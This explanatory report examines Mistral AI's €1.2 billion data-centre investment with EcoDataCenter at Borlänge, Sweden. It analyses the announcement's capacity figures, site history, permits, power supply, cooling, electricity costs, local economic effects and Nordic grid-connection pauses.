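# Mistral's €1.2 billion data-centre investment in Sweden

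## What Mistral and EcoDataCenter announced on 11 February 2026

On 11 February 2026, Mistral AI, a French AI developer, and EcoDataCenter, a Swedish data-centre operator, announced a €1.2 billion investment in an AI data centre in Borlänge, central Sweden. They plan to open it in 2027. It is Mistral's first infrastructure investment outside France. The companies presented the project as a step toward European technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to use and control technology without needing the consent of foreign companies or governments.

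### The two companies

Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, had worked at Google DeepMind and the other two at Meta. The company develops large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes many of them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them on their own machines. It sells mainly to businesses and governments. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, which summarises a Financial Times interview with Mensch, Mistral had partnerships with five European governments and more than 100 enterprise clients, including the oil company TotalEnergies, the bank HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

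ASML is a shareholder in Mistral as well as a customer. It led the September 2025 funding round, in which investors put in €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including the new money, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Mistral still had that valuation when it announced the Swedish project; a later round raised it to €21 billion in September 2026. The €1.2 billion investment equals about 70 per cent of the 2025 round, Mistral's largest at the time of the announcement, and more than three times the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) of a little over $400 million.

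A developer that lets customers download its models can manage without its own data centres. In August 2026, most of Mistral's customers still ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). The Borlänge data centre belongs to a newer business, Mistral Compute, a cloud service that sells access to the company's models and rents out GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. In the launch text, *Mistral Compute* (2025), Mistral AI offered services ranging from bare-metal servers, which customers rent and set up themselves, to a platform that Mistral fully manages, and thanked ten launch partners, including BNP Paribas, Orange and Thales.

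This business was very young when Mistral committed to Sweden. The timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* lists "first external customers onboarded" under March 2026, a month after the Borlänge announcement.

EcoDataCenter is about a decade older than Mistral. The company dates its founding to 2014, as does the Nordic Investment Bank, one of its lenders (*EcoDC AB*, 2024). The trade publication Data Center Dynamics dates it to 2015, when the local energy company Falu Energi & Vatten and the operator EcoDC AB formed a joint venture (*French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility*, available via BeBeez, 2026). The earlier date may refer to EcoDC AB and the later one to the joint venture. The company opened its data centre in Falun, some 20 km from Borlänge, in 2019. Its owner is Areim, a Swedish fund manager that took a majority stake in 2018.

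In April 2025 EcoDataCenter sold three sites in Stockholm and Piteå to concentrate on very large customers. It already had two such customers in the AI industry, the German translation company DeepL and the American GPU rental firm CoreWeave.

### How an AI data centre works

An AI data centre is a building full of GPUs and the equipment that powers and cools them. The GPUs sit in tall metal cabinets called racks. According to *European 1MW rack is on the way in the H-DINI project* (2025), from the Swedish state research institute RISE, the most powerful AI rack at the end of 2025 drew about 120 kilowatts. Practically all of that power turns into heat.

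This is why the industry states the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) rather than in floor area or number of machines. Power and cooling limit how many racks a building can hold. They also outlast the computers, which an operator may replace several times over the life of the building. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, enough for about eight racks of the kind RISE describes, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A figure in megawatts may refer to the IT load, which is the power that reaches the computers, or to the whole site, including cooling and other overheads. If it refers to the whole site, the same figure supports fewer racks.

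EcoDataCenter lists colocation first among its lines of business. In colocation, one company builds and runs the building, power and cooling, and a tenant installs its own computers there. The landlord pays for construction, and the tenant pays for the computers and the rent. A headline sum for such a project could therefore count either company's spending or both.

The computers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers against huge quantities of text, and may require thousands of GPUs to run together for weeks. Inference runs the finished model for users in many small jobs, whose volume rises and falls with the working day. Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral would use the same chips for both, serving customers by day and training new models at night. The plan makes sense for a company that sells to businesses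 and earns about 60 per cent of its revenue in Europe, because most of its customers finish work at about the same time.

### The joint press release

The press release that EcoDataCenter (2026) published for both companies is short on numbers. It contains one sum, €1.2 billion, and one date, 2027.

According to the companies, EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the infrastructure at its Borlänge site. Mistral will install the computers, which will use Vera Rubin GPUs from Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the world's AI processors. The facility is to support both the development and the operation of Mistral's next models, which covers training and inference. This arrangement amounts to colocation, although the word does not appear in the release. Data Center Dynamics reported the deal as a lease in an article reposted by BeBeez, although the headline described Mistral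 as signing a deal "to build" the facility.

In the release, the two companies jointly announce "a strategic, long-term investment of €1.2 billion in Sweden's digital infrastructure" but do not specify who pays. Inti Landauro of Reuters wrote that Mistral would invest the money. Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* also attributes the sum to Mistral but describes the data centre as only part of the investment. If the €1.2 billion is all Mistral's, it presumably covers computers and years of rent. If it includes EcoDataCenter's construction spending, Mistral's share could be much smaller.

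The companies also left out:

- the capacity of the facility in megawatts, and the number of GPUs;
- the length of the contract, beyond the word "long-term";
- how the €1.2 billion divides between building, computers and running costs;
- the number of years over which they will spend it.

The spending period matters because €1.2 billion is €240 million a year over five years but €80 million a year over fifteen, a large difference for a company with Mistral's revenue. Later documents do not specify the period. EIB's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) puts the total cost of a Mistral computing project at about €3 billion, but that figure covers France and Sweden together.

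The number of buildings is also uncertain, because the release's headline refers to one data centre and its text to "AI-specialized data centers".

### What Mensch added in Stockholm

Mensch supplied the missing capacity figure on the day of the announcement at Techarena, a technology conference in Stockholm. Tech.eu reported that he described a 23 MW facility, "which is quite significant and can actually serve a lot of enterprises". The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times interview gives the same figure. Neither account specifies whether he meant the IT load or the whole site. If all 23 MW reached the computers, it would power about 190 of the racks that RISE describes. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the Vera Rubin machines planned for Borlänge are a later generation with a different power draw.

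Mensch's description of 23 MW as "quite significant" holds for serving enterprises, the purpose he named, but 23 MW is small for training models to compete with the largest American developers. It is close to the 24 MW expansion that EcoDataCenter planned at Falun in 2024 with a loan from the NIB, and a little over half the size of a 40 MW cluster that Mistral was developing in France with the cloud company Scaleway. It is also less than a tenth of the 250 MW that EcoDataCenter plans for the first phase of the Borlänge campus. Mistral has since set a goal of 1 GW across the European Union by 2030, of which Borlänge would supply just over 2 per cent.

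Mensch said he chose Sweden for its low-carbon electricity, but most of his argument concerned customers. He called it "a bit of a trap" to think of AI as something that states own, and urged Europeans to act as a single market in which companies and governments buy European technology. American firms can scale quickly, he argued, because their home market is big. Crowdfund Insider's *Mistral AI to Support Swedens AI Infrastructure with €1.2 Billion* reports that he also said every country or community needs a way to build AI that it can control and own. Sovereignty in this sense is also a sales argument, since a data centre in Borlänge is profitable only if enough buyers prefer a European supplier. Mensch did not want to rely only on those buyers, and told the same audience that Mistral was "really a global company".

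Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister and business minister, gave political stability as a different reason to build there, calling it Europe's advantage over the United States. She said Sweden's position on AI would not change overnight "in a new tweet".

### Two versions of the sovereignty claim

The English press release and the report by the news agency AFP differ somewhat in their claims. In the release, the partnership "aims to deliver a fully European AI stack", with data processed and stored in Europe. In AFP's report, which Black Belt News Network carried in full, Mistral was offering "a completely European AI solution". The release calls the project a significant step toward strengthening Europe's technological autonomy, while AFP quoted Mistral describing "a major step toward Europe's technological independence".

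AFP probably worked from a different text. It filed from Paris, according to the dateline in Malay Mail's *French AI firm Mistral invests €1.2b in first overseas data centres* (2026), and Landauro mentions that EcoDataCenter and Mistral issued separate statements. AFP may have translated a French statement from Mistral, which would explain the differences. If so, "completely" and "fully" may be translations of the same French word, and the difference between them matters little.

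Two other differences matter more. The release describes an aim, while AFP's sentence describes something Mistral already offers. The release also uses "stack" where AFP uses "solution". An AI stack consists of the layers an AI service depends on, from energy, buildings and chips to cloud software, models and applications. Calling a stack fully European is therefore a claim about every layer, yet the companies promised Nvidia's chips in the same release. "Solution" is looser, because a customer could reasonably call a service European if a European company sells it and runs it in Europe, whoever made the processors. The companies chose the more demanding noun for the English text, though they softened it with "aims to".

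### Two errors in circulation

Errors in some reports of the announcement have spread. The headline on the Data Center Dynamics article, as BeBeez reposted it, gives the deal as $1.2 billion, but the article itself gives €1.2 billion and converts it to $1.42 billion. Reuters, using that day's exchange rate, converted it to $1.43 billion, so the headline understates the sum by about $230 million. The Decoder's conversion, $1.3 billion, is also too low. According to the trade magazine DCNN, EcoDataCenter and its owner had separately raised about €1.2 billion over two years, which could be confused with Mistral's investment. That money funded EcoDataCenter's general growth, and the match with the Mistral figure appears to be a coincidence.

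The other error concerns the opening date. AI Directory, citing TechCrunch, reported that Mistral aimed to start operating the Swedish data centre by the second quarter of 2026, although it noted that another report pointed to 2027. The companies give 2027 as the date, and EcoDataCenter broke ground at Borlänge only in September 2025. The earlier date almost certainly belongs to a different Mistral site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel near Paris. The law firm Linklaters, which advised seven banks on an $830 million financing for Nvidia hardware there, said operations at that site would start in the second quarter of 2026.

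## The Borlänge site: land, power supply, permits and timetable

The data centre is being built at Kvarnsveden, an industrial district about 4 km north of the centre of Borlänge and 150 metres west of the river Dalälven. A paper mill operated there from 1898 to 2021, according to Sweco's *Dagvattenutredning inför ansökan om tillstånd enligt miljöbalken* (2026), a stormwater study the engineering firm prepared for EcoDataCenter. Its last operator was the forestry company Stora Enso. Paper mills use a lot of electricity, and the area still has a switchyard, a heating plant and a railway siding, with a hydropower station in the river alongside. The mill also left metals, chlorophenols and other pollutants in the soil.

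Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, bought the Kvarnsveden site in 2022 and hoped to produce battery cells there by 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported. It obtained an environmental permit in February 2023, then postponed the start to 2026 or 2027, and gave up the project in the summer of 2024. A court revoked the permit that December. Northvolt's plans still helped the next owner, EcoDataCenter, whose first halls are on the northern part of the site. The municipality had rezoned that part for the battery plant in 2023, allowing industrial buildings 35 to 45 metres high.

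Borlänge municipality then bought all 60 hectares of the land from Northvolt. In September 2024 it announced the sale of about 20 hectares to EcoDataCenter for SEK 400 million (about $39 million at the time). The parties completed the sale on 25 October. *Dagvattenutredning EcoDC Borlänge AB*, an earlier stormwater study by Sweco (Johansson and Engström, 2024), reports that by December only one mill building, PM12, still stood on EcoDataCenter's plot.

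Construction began in September 2025, according to EcoDataCenter (2025), which also disclosed an exclusive agreement to buy more land at the site. Baxtel's industry directory entry *EcoDataCenter* lists this purchase as about 20 hectares for SEK 200 million, half the price per hectare of the first plot. The company completed the purchase that autumn, according to Briab's *Riskutredning Sevesoverksamhet* (2026), an accident-risk study in EcoDataCenter's latest permit application.

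### What the megawatt figures measure

Six figures in megawatts are in circulation for Borlänge, and they measure four different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 MW | Mistral's share | Mensch, at Techarena |
| 24 MW | IT load of the first two buildings | Baxtel |
| 250 MW | Power available to the campus at launch | EcoDataCenter |
| 600 MW | Power the campus might have later | EcoDataCenter |
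| 760 MW | Fuel input of the backup generators under the 2025 permit | Briab |
| 2,700 MW | Fuel input of the backup generators in the new application | Briab |

The megawatt figures for the campus describe its access to electricity. In September 2024 EcoDataCenter planned for at least 240 MW, and the municipal utility, Borlänge Energi, thought the site could reach 360 MW. A year later the upper figure was 600 MW. Filling the campus with computers will take much longer than connecting it to power. Baxtel expects up to nine buildings over eight to ten years. w.media's *EcoDataCenter secures land for third Swedish data center campus* (2026) puts Borlänge and Falun at more than 500 MW combined "once complete in 2027", which can only refer to available power.

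Mistral's 23 MW is about 9 per cent of the 250 MW and under 4 per cent of the 600 MW. If Mensch meant 23 MW of IT load, Mistral's share of the site's electricity is slightly higher, because cooling the machines also uses power.

Baxtel is the only source for the 24 MW figure for the first two buildings. If it is right, Mistral has rented almost all of their capacity. EcoDataCenter planned an expansion of the same size at Falun in 2024, so the figure may reflect a mix-up between the two sites.

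The permit file allows an indirect check. AFRY's *Bullerutredning EcoDC Borlänge* (2026), the noise study in the new application, lists eight backup generators each for B1 and B2, the smallest buildings on the plan, and between 16 and 44 for each of the others. If all the generators are about the same size, each supplies a little under 3 MW of electricity, and the 16 at B1 and B2 supply about 46 MW. That is comfortably enough for an IT load of 24 MW, or somewhat more, after allowing for cooling and reserve generators. Baxtel's figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and B1 and B2 may not be the two buildings it refers to.

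The two largest figures in the table, 2,700 MW and 760 MW, are the most misleading because they measure the energy in the fuel that the generators burn, only about 30 per cent of which becomes electricity. Briab converts the 2,700 MW into roughly 800 MW of electrical output, including reserve machines. At the same efficiency, the 760 MW in the existing permit gives about 230 MW. Taking 2,700 MW as the size of the data centre would overstate even the 600 MW campus more than fourfold.

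### Owners, lenders and other tenants

EcoDataCenter holds the site through subsidiaries. EcoDC Borlänge AB owns the land, according to Borlänge kommun's *Undersökning av betydande miljöpåverkan* (2026), a screening of the environmental effects of a zoning change. EcoDC 2 AB, which belongs to EcoDC Group AB, is the applicant for the new permit. Areim paid around SEK 200 million for its majority stake in EcoDataCenter, Data Center Dynamics reported, and merged the company with another Swedish operator, Fortlax, in 2019.

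EcoDataCenter's lenders are mostly European banks. In November 2023 it borrowed €170 million from KfW IPEX, Kommunalkredit, Investec and NIBC, according to Baxtel. In July 2024 NIB lent it SEK 280 million (about €24 million) for five years to expand its Falun site (NIB, 2024). Both loans predate the purchase of the Borlänge land. Some of the money for building there probably comes from the roughly €1.2 billion that EcoDataCenter and Areim raised for the company's general growth.

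The other well-known tenants, CoreWeave and DeepL, are at Falun. DeepL has a large Nvidia GB200 system there, which EcoDataCenter described as the first of its kind in Europe. EcoDataCenter has therefore already housed machines much like the Vera Rubin systems Mistral plans to install, which are one generation newer and also dense and liquid-cooled.

Mistral is the only publicly known tenant at Borlänge, although Microsoft may use some of its capacity. Peter Michelson, EcoDataCenter's chief executive, has talked of connecting Borlänge with Falun so that customers could build very large computing clusters across both sites.

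### From the regional grid to the server halls

The campus gets its electricity from the regional grid through a station at Kvarnsveden owned by the network company Ellevio. Baxtel reports that Borlänge Energi is building two substations next to the server halls to reduce the voltage from 145 kilovolts to 10. Grid companies transmit large amounts of power at high voltage because this requires less current, so the lines lose less energy as heat. Computers run on far lower voltages, so transformers in or beside the halls have to reduce the voltage further.

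When EcoDataCenter completed the land purchase in October 2024, it described 250 MW as "already in place". At most, this was true of the grid connection, since Borlänge Energi still had to build the substations that would carry the power to the halls. Briab lists six substations for the full campus, two with about 16 tonnes of transformer oil each and four with about 35 tonnes each. The two smaller ones are probably those now under construction, with larger transformers to follow for larger buildings.

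Borlänge Energi is strengthening the town's electricity network at the same time. NIB's *Municipality of Borlänge* (2026) describes a SEK 250 million credit facility that the municipality will lend on to the utility for electricity grids, drinking water and sewers. The grid programme runs from 2025 to 2029 and covers the whole distribution network, so the data centre is at most one of several beneficiaries.

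The regional grid is very reliable. Using data from Borlänge Energi, AFRY calculated that outages over the past ten years totalled 2.78 hours, an average of 17 minutes a year. The most recent was in 2018 and lasted 29 minutes. Without backup power, an interruption of even a few seconds would shut down every computer in the building, and Mistral could lose hours of work on a training run. Data centres usually run on batteries until their generators start.

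EcoDataCenter plans about 280 generators for the full campus, running mainly on HVO, a diesel substitute made from vegetable oils and waste fats. It will store about 8,000 cubic metres of fuel. By a rough calculation from HVO's energy content, that would last a little over a day with every generator at full output, and longer in practice because some are spares. Staff will run each generator for about an hour a month, ten months a year. Once or twice a year, they will run all the generators at one building together for two or three hours.

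### Cooling

Air cannot easily remove 120 kilowatts of heat from a single rack, so dense GPU racks use liquid coolant, which absorbs far more heat than the same volume of air. Usually, the coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the processors and passes its heat to a separate circuit that serves the whole building.

According to the permit file, the building's side of this system may hold between 80 and 320 cubic metres of a water and glycol mixture per hall, which carries heat without freezing in winter. Most of the coolers are on the roofs, where fans blow outdoor air past the pipes. EcoDataCenter also plans chillers, which work like large refrigerators and can cool the liquid below the outdoor temperature on warm days. The chillers will use ammonia, an efficient but toxic refrigerant.

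Some of the rooftop coolers may also use water, which chills the incoming air as it evaporates. Based on evidence from Falun, Sweco expects this process to leave 500 to 3,400 cubic metres of surplus water per building per year. EcoDataCenter also advertises cooling from the Dalälven on its website, but AFRY modelled about 630 air coolers for the full campus, so river water does not appear to replace them.

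### What the permits cover

Sweden requires an environmental permit for backup generators on this scale, because they burn fuel, but not for a grid-connected data centre itself. Case M 372-25, in the Land and Environment Court at Nacka, therefore formally concerned the generators, although the application also covered the data centre.

EcoDC Borlänge AB submitted an environmental impact assessment with its application. In a public notice dated 4 March, *Kungörelse* (2025), Nacka tingsrätt invited written comments until 4 April and said it might decide the case without a main hearing. The court granted the permit on 10 September 2025, capping fuel input at 760 MW. EcoDataCenter announced the start of construction two weeks later.

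Plans at the time of the application showed five data-centre buildings, all on the northern part of the site. According to Briab, four buildings were under construction within the limits of this permit in spring 2026. If Mistral's halls are among these four, as the 2027 opening implies, Mistral need not wait for another environmental permit.

EcoDataCenter states on its website that all environmental permits "have been approved", but this is true only of the first stage. In May 2026 the company was still seeking the larger permit that the rest of the campus needs, for about 13 buildings on 33 hectares. It had also asked the municipality to rezone a 1.2-hectare strip beside the road to allow buildings up to 35 metres high. The current plan limits them to 5 or 10 metres.

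The expansion raises several problems that the first few buildings pose on a smaller scale:

- *Noise.* With all 13 buildings running, AFRY calculated that the coolers would exceed the night-time guideline of 40 decibels at two of the nearest homes. The worst result was 44 decibels, in Borlänge kommun's *Planbeskrivning detaljplan för del av Kvarnsveden 3:392*, the draft zoning plan. Screens or quieter coolers could bring it down to 40.
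- *Fuel.* The stored fuel would weigh more than 6,000 tonnes. This brings the site under the lower tier of the Seveso rules, the EU's regime for preventing major chemical accidents, which starts at 2,500 tonnes for such fuels.
- *Ammonia.* A school and several homes are close to the planned halls. The municipality considers the risk from a leak low, provided that EcoDataCenter maintains the chillers properly and installs gas detectors and alarms.
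- *Polluted soil.* EcoDataCenter has to test and clean the ground in stages as it builds, in consultation with the county administrative board.

These could delay the expansion or make it more expensive, but none looks likely to stop it, since the consultants propose a remedy for each. The court may also attach conditions to the larger permit.

### Construction and the 2027 opening

EcoDataCenter's construction partner is ByggPartner, according to BeBeez's *EcoDataCenter breaks ground on Borlänge, Sweden data center* (2025). In April 2026 the installation company Bravida announced about SEK 200 million of work, including electricity supply, power and lighting, in two data centres at Borlänge. It expects to finish in mid-2027. The two data centres are probably the buildings in which Baxtel places Mistral.

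In July, Bravida (2026) announced a much bigger contract, worth SEK 650 million, for electrical work and industrial piping. Baxtel says this contract is for the third building, due for completion in the first quarter of 2028. The contracts differ in scope, so their values are a poor guide to the size of the buildings. But the new order shows that EcoDataCenter is committing money to capacity beyond Mistral's 23 MW, either because it has another tenant or expects to find one.

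The schedule has probably slipped by a few months. In September 2025 EcoDataCenter expected to complete the first data centre in early 2027, but it now lists mid-2027 for the first phase on its website. These could be different milestones, since one building may be ready before the whole phase, but Bravida's date for the electrical work also suggests mid-2027. The companies' public target is still 2027. In late August 2026 w.media described the site as under construction, with completion in 2027.

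Before Mistral can install its computers, Borlänge Energi must finish and connect the substations, and Bravida must complete the electrical systems. The contractors then have to fill and test the cooling circuits and start up the backup generators. Mistral could begin earlier if EcoDataCenter hands over one hall before the other. Otherwise, it can start installing racks at full scale around the middle of 2027. A cluster of this size normally takes months to install and test, so an opening in the second half of 2027 is realistic, but a further delay of six months would push it into 2028.

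## Why Sweden: electricity, climate and what the region gains

Mensch said Mistral chose Sweden for its low-carbon electricity. Tech.eu reports that he linked this to Mistral's many European business customers, who he said were very concerned about sustainability. Large companies often report their suppliers' emissions along with their own, so a low-carbon data centre makes Mistral's service easier to sell to them.

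He is right about the electricity. Hydropower supplies about 40 per cent of Swedish generation, nuclear power a little under 30 per cent and wind about a quarter. Generating a kilowatt-hour causes roughly 35 grams of carbon dioxide emissions in Sweden, 45 in France and 340 in Germany, counted over the whole life of the power stations.

A constant load of 23 MW uses about 201 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. At those intensities, it would cause about 7,000 tonnes of emissions in Sweden, 9,000 in France and 68,000 in Germany. Low-carbon power is therefore a strong reason to choose Sweden over Germany, but a weak reason to choose it over France, where Mistral already had data-centre projects.

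EcoDataCenter goes further than Mensch and advertises 100 per cent renewable electricity at Borlänge, from local hydropower and wind. This claim depends on contracts, because the grid delivers the same mix, including nuclear power, to everyone connected to it. EcoDataCenter has one such contract with the Finnish energy company Fortum, which Baxtel describes as a four-year deal, from 2026 to 2030, for power from a hydroelectric plant on the Dalälven. Data Center Map's *EcoDataCenter 1* gives the contract's size as 10 MW and lists it under Falun, so it may not cover Borlänge. Even if it did, 10 MW is less than half of Mistral's load. Buying the output of an existing plant also adds no low-carbon generation to the grid.

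### What the electricity costs

If Mensch's 23 MW refers to the IT load, cooling and other overheads come on top of the 201 GWh. CORDIS's *On the path to green, clean and economical data centres throughout Europe*, an account of an EU-funded project in northern Sweden, puts cooling at about 40 per cent of a typical data centre's electricity, which would raise the total to at least 336 GWh. A modern liquid-cooled hall has much lower overheads. Assuming 15 per cent, which is reasonable for a new building in a cold climate, the total is about 232 GWh.

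Sweden has four electricity price areas. Borlänge is in SE3, which also contains Stockholm and usually has higher prices than the two northern areas, where most of the hydropower is. The comparison below uses average wholesale prices for 2024 and approximate tax rates, with Sweden's at the 2026 level, and excludes grid fees.

| | Sweden (SE3) | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price per MWh | €36 | €58 | €79 |
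| Electricity tax per MWh, large data centre | €33 | €12 | €21 |
| Price and tax together | €69 | €70 | €100 |
| Yearly bill for 232 GWh | €16 million | €16 million | €23 million |

On these figures, electricity tax cancels Sweden's price advantage over France. Until July 2023, large data centres in Sweden paid the same reduced rate as manufacturers, SEK 0.006 per kilowatt-hour. The government then abolished the reduction for data centres, and in 2026 they pay the full SEK 0.36. The difference is roughly €7.5 million a year for Mistral's share of Borlänge. Manufacturers kept the reduced rate, which would still apply to a paper mill on the same land.

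Wholesale prices vary a lot from year to year, and a change of €10 per MWh moves the bill by about €2.3 million. During the 2022 energy crisis, prices in SE3 averaged around €130 per MWh. A return to that price would raise the wholesale part of the bill from about €8 million to €30 million.

The ordinary electricity bill of €16 million a year equals 1.3 per cent of the €1.2 billion investment, and five years of it come to less than 7 per cent. Building in Germany would cost about €7 million a year more, which is probably too little to decide where a project of this size goes. Mistral also didn't choose the cheapest part of Sweden. Wholesale power in the two northern areas averaged about €25 per MWh in 2024, and building there would have saved the company about €2.5 million a year.

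### Speed, land and cold air

A month's delay costs far more than a month's electricity. If Mistral and EcoDataCenter spread the €1.2 billion over five years, the project costs €20 million a month, which is more than its electricity bill for a whole year. Over fifteen years, it would still cost nearly €7 million a month. A developer short of computing capacity should therefore accept somewhat more expensive power if that gets its machines running sooner.

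Other developers reason the same way. Kritik Bakış's *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026), a repost of an article by Joel Khalili of WIRED, quotes Jouni Salonen of Business Finland, the Finnish investment agency, who says that "quick access to power" is now the main criterion. European data centres used to cluster around cities such as Frankfurt, London and Paris because financial traders and other customers needed very fast responses. AI users can tolerate a little more distance, since a signal between Borlänge and Paris takes around a hundredth of a second each way, while a chatbot may take several seconds to write its answer.

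France exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024, hundreds of times what Mistral will use in Sweden. But a developer also needs a site with a large grid connection, suitable zoning and someone ready to build. Borlänge had all of these, and construction was already under way. Mistral's realistic alternative was probably a later opening elsewhere, including in France, rather than a cheaper one.

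The climate helps less than it once did. Borlänge's average temperature is about 5°C, against about 12°C in Paris, so outdoor air can do most of the cooling. But Capacity's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter launch Sweden AI data centre project* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Rubin chips can run on cooling water warm enough to make traditional chillers unnecessary. Outdoor air can cool water that warm in much of Europe. If Borlänge's climate cut the overhead from 25 per cent to 15, it would save Mistral about €1.4 million a year.

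### Reusing the heat

EcoDataCenter has long promoted its Falun data centre as a site that reuses the heat from its computers. The company's sustainability chief, John Wernvik, told the Guardian that the municipality initiated the project in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Sweden's Falun Data Center Reuses Computing Heat for District Heating*. The site now has 80 MW of power for computing and cooling.

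Much of the surplus heat there dries wood pellets, a fuel made from timber-industry waste. Drying suits this heat because it needs plenty of warm air but not very high temperatures. Some heat also goes into Falun's district-heating network, which pipes hot water to buildings across the town. That water usually has to be much hotter than the air leaving a server hall, so operators often need heat pumps to raise the temperature. Liquid-cooled machines make this easier because their coolant comes out warmer.

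Reusing the heat has had a very small climate benefit. Vattenfall, the state-owned Swedish power company, reports that it cut emissions by EcoDataCenter's partners by 165 tonnes in 2023, two tonnes more than the year before. At the carbon intensity used above, Mistral's computers at Borlänge would cause that much in just over a week. The benefit is probably small because Swedish heating plants already burn mostly waste wood and other biofuels, so the data centre's heat replaces little fossil fuel. Reuse can still save biofuel for others to burn, a benefit that carbon dioxide figures may not include.

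EcoDataCenter also advertises a link to Borlänge Energi's heating plants. Mistral's 23 MW could in principle supply about 200 GWh of heat a year, roughly what 10,000 detached houses use. The town could take much less than that, because the computers produce the same amount of heat all year, while demand for heating falls in summer.

### Jobs and public income

According to EconoTimes, the Guardian put employment at 200 to 300 people, apparently for the whole Borlänge site. This would replace only part of what the town lost. Stora Enso's paper mill had about 440 employees when it closed, and Northvolt had talked of more than 1,000 jobs at a battery plant that, unlike the data centre, is not being built.

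Construction brings more work, but only for a few years. Wernvik said 90 per cent of EcoDataCenter's suppliers are local and that it spends 60 per cent of its capital expenditure locally. These are the company's own figures, and "local" could cover a wide area. They also describe EcoDataCenter's spending, not Mistral's. Most of the money for Mistral's largest purchase, the computers, will go to Nvidia and its suppliers abroad.

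Swedish municipalities get most of their revenue from residents' income tax. Corporation tax, property tax on industrial buildings and electricity tax all go to the state. If 200 to 300 employees lived in Borlänge and each earned SEK 450,000 a year, they would pay the municipality about SEK 20–30 million a year, at a local tax rate of around 22 per cent. The municipality would gain less than that, because some of them would have had other jobs there anyway and Sweden redistributes tax income between municipalities. The state would collect more than SEK 80 million a year in electricity tax from Mistral's 23 MW alone.

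Borlänge also received money from selling the land, though not all of it was profit, and its utility will earn fees for carrying the power. The municipality supported the project through its decisions on land and zoning. In nearby Smedjebacken, where EcoDataCenter plans a third campus in the region, council leader Fredrik Rönning gave jobs as the motive, telling Bioenergy International that an establishment on this scale "means a great deal for the local labor market".

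### Competition for the grid

Mistral's 23 MW load is too small to affect Swedish electricity prices noticeably, since it is roughly 0.1 per cent of the country's peak demand of about 25,000 MW. The 600 MW that EcoDataCenter hopes for would be 2.4 per cent, and EcoDataCenter is only one of many developers. RISE's *Conference in Falun* (2026) describes the growth of data centres in Dalarna, the region around Falun and Borlänge, as among the largest in the country and says it will greatly increase demand for power.

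On 3 December 2026 the state grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, paused decisions on new connections for customers that need 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until 30 June 2027, though data centres that produce their own power may be exempt. The operator's director general, Maja Lundbäck, warned that more large users could raise prices and increase the need for imports, at the expense of existing households and companies. The applications total nearly 8,000 MW, as much as five or six medium-sized nuclear reactors produce, according to Land's *Svenska kraftnät pausar nya datacenter för att rädda elnätet*.

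*Who gets paid while Sweden holds 2,750 MW?*, in the newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026), reports that existing agreements and reserved capacity are safe, and that Svenska kraftnät has already allotted 7,150 MW to new or larger users due to start by 2035. Mistral's opening should go ahead as planned, because its 23 MW fits within the 250 MW EcoDataCenter already has. The pause could delay EcoDataCenter's growth from 250 to 600 MW, unless it has already reserved the extra capacity. Meanwhile, the pause makes existing connections more valuable, which strengthens EcoDataCenter's position with its next tenants.

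The clearest local opposition is in Skellefteå, on the northern coast, where the American operator EdgeConneX plans a data centre. Evertiq's *EdgeConneX datacenter kan ge 2 500 arbetstillfällen i Skellefteå* (2026) cites estimates of 1,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, but also reports concerns about environmental damage and higher electricity prices. Land reports that a protest there has gathered more than 5,000 signatures. In Borlänge the known problems are more local, chiefly noise and the storage of fuel and ammonia.

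National politicians want both the investment and cheap power. At Techarena, Busch said that success in AI would depend on "who builds the most trusted system", not who had the biggest models. But as energy minister, she told her EU counterparts in March that Sweden would halt new or upgraded cables to continental Europe unless the EU changed its planned grid legislation. "The EU should not receive Swedes' electricity money," she said, according to Government Offices of Sweden's *Government moves forward with assignment on international power cables* (2026). The government then allowed Svenska kraftnät to pause a cable upgrade to Denmark, and in June it dropped three planned cables, according to Sævold's *Sverige skroter planer om nye utenlandskabler* (2026).

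More cables would let producers export more power when prices are higher abroad, which tends to raise prices in Sweden. Limiting cables therefore helps Swedish households and the data centres that compete with them for power. But it fits poorly with Mensch's appeal, at the same conference as Busch, for Europe to act as a single market.

Mistral's facility is small among the AI data centres planned in the Nordic countries. Khalili counted more than 50 data centres under construction or soon to be in the region, and OpenAI has announced 100,000 GPUs at a single site in Arctic Norway. EcoDataCenter's Smedjebacken campus is to start with 150 MW. In Jokkmokk, in the far north of Sweden, the developer Fossefall has signed a grid agreement for 65 MW with an option for another 135 MW, according to Evertiq's *Fossefall tecknar nätanslutningsavtal för AI-fabrik i Jokkmokk* (2026).

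Some of these plans may never become buildings. Kevin Restivo of the property consultancy CBRE told Khalili that some operators are hoarding sites and power they do not yet need, partly to keep them from competitors. This makes it hard for grid companies to tell real demand from precaution, and several have stopped taking new requests for a while:

- Denmark's Energinet paused new grid connections in March 2026, initially for three months, according to doi.dk's *Energinets pauses new connections to the electricity grid* (2026).
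- Norway's Statnett stopped reserving capacity for data centres in November, until August 2027 at the latest, as Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) reports. Besides the capacity already reserved or in the queue, it had requests for 18,000 MW. The government wants to favour data centres that contribute more to society, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026).

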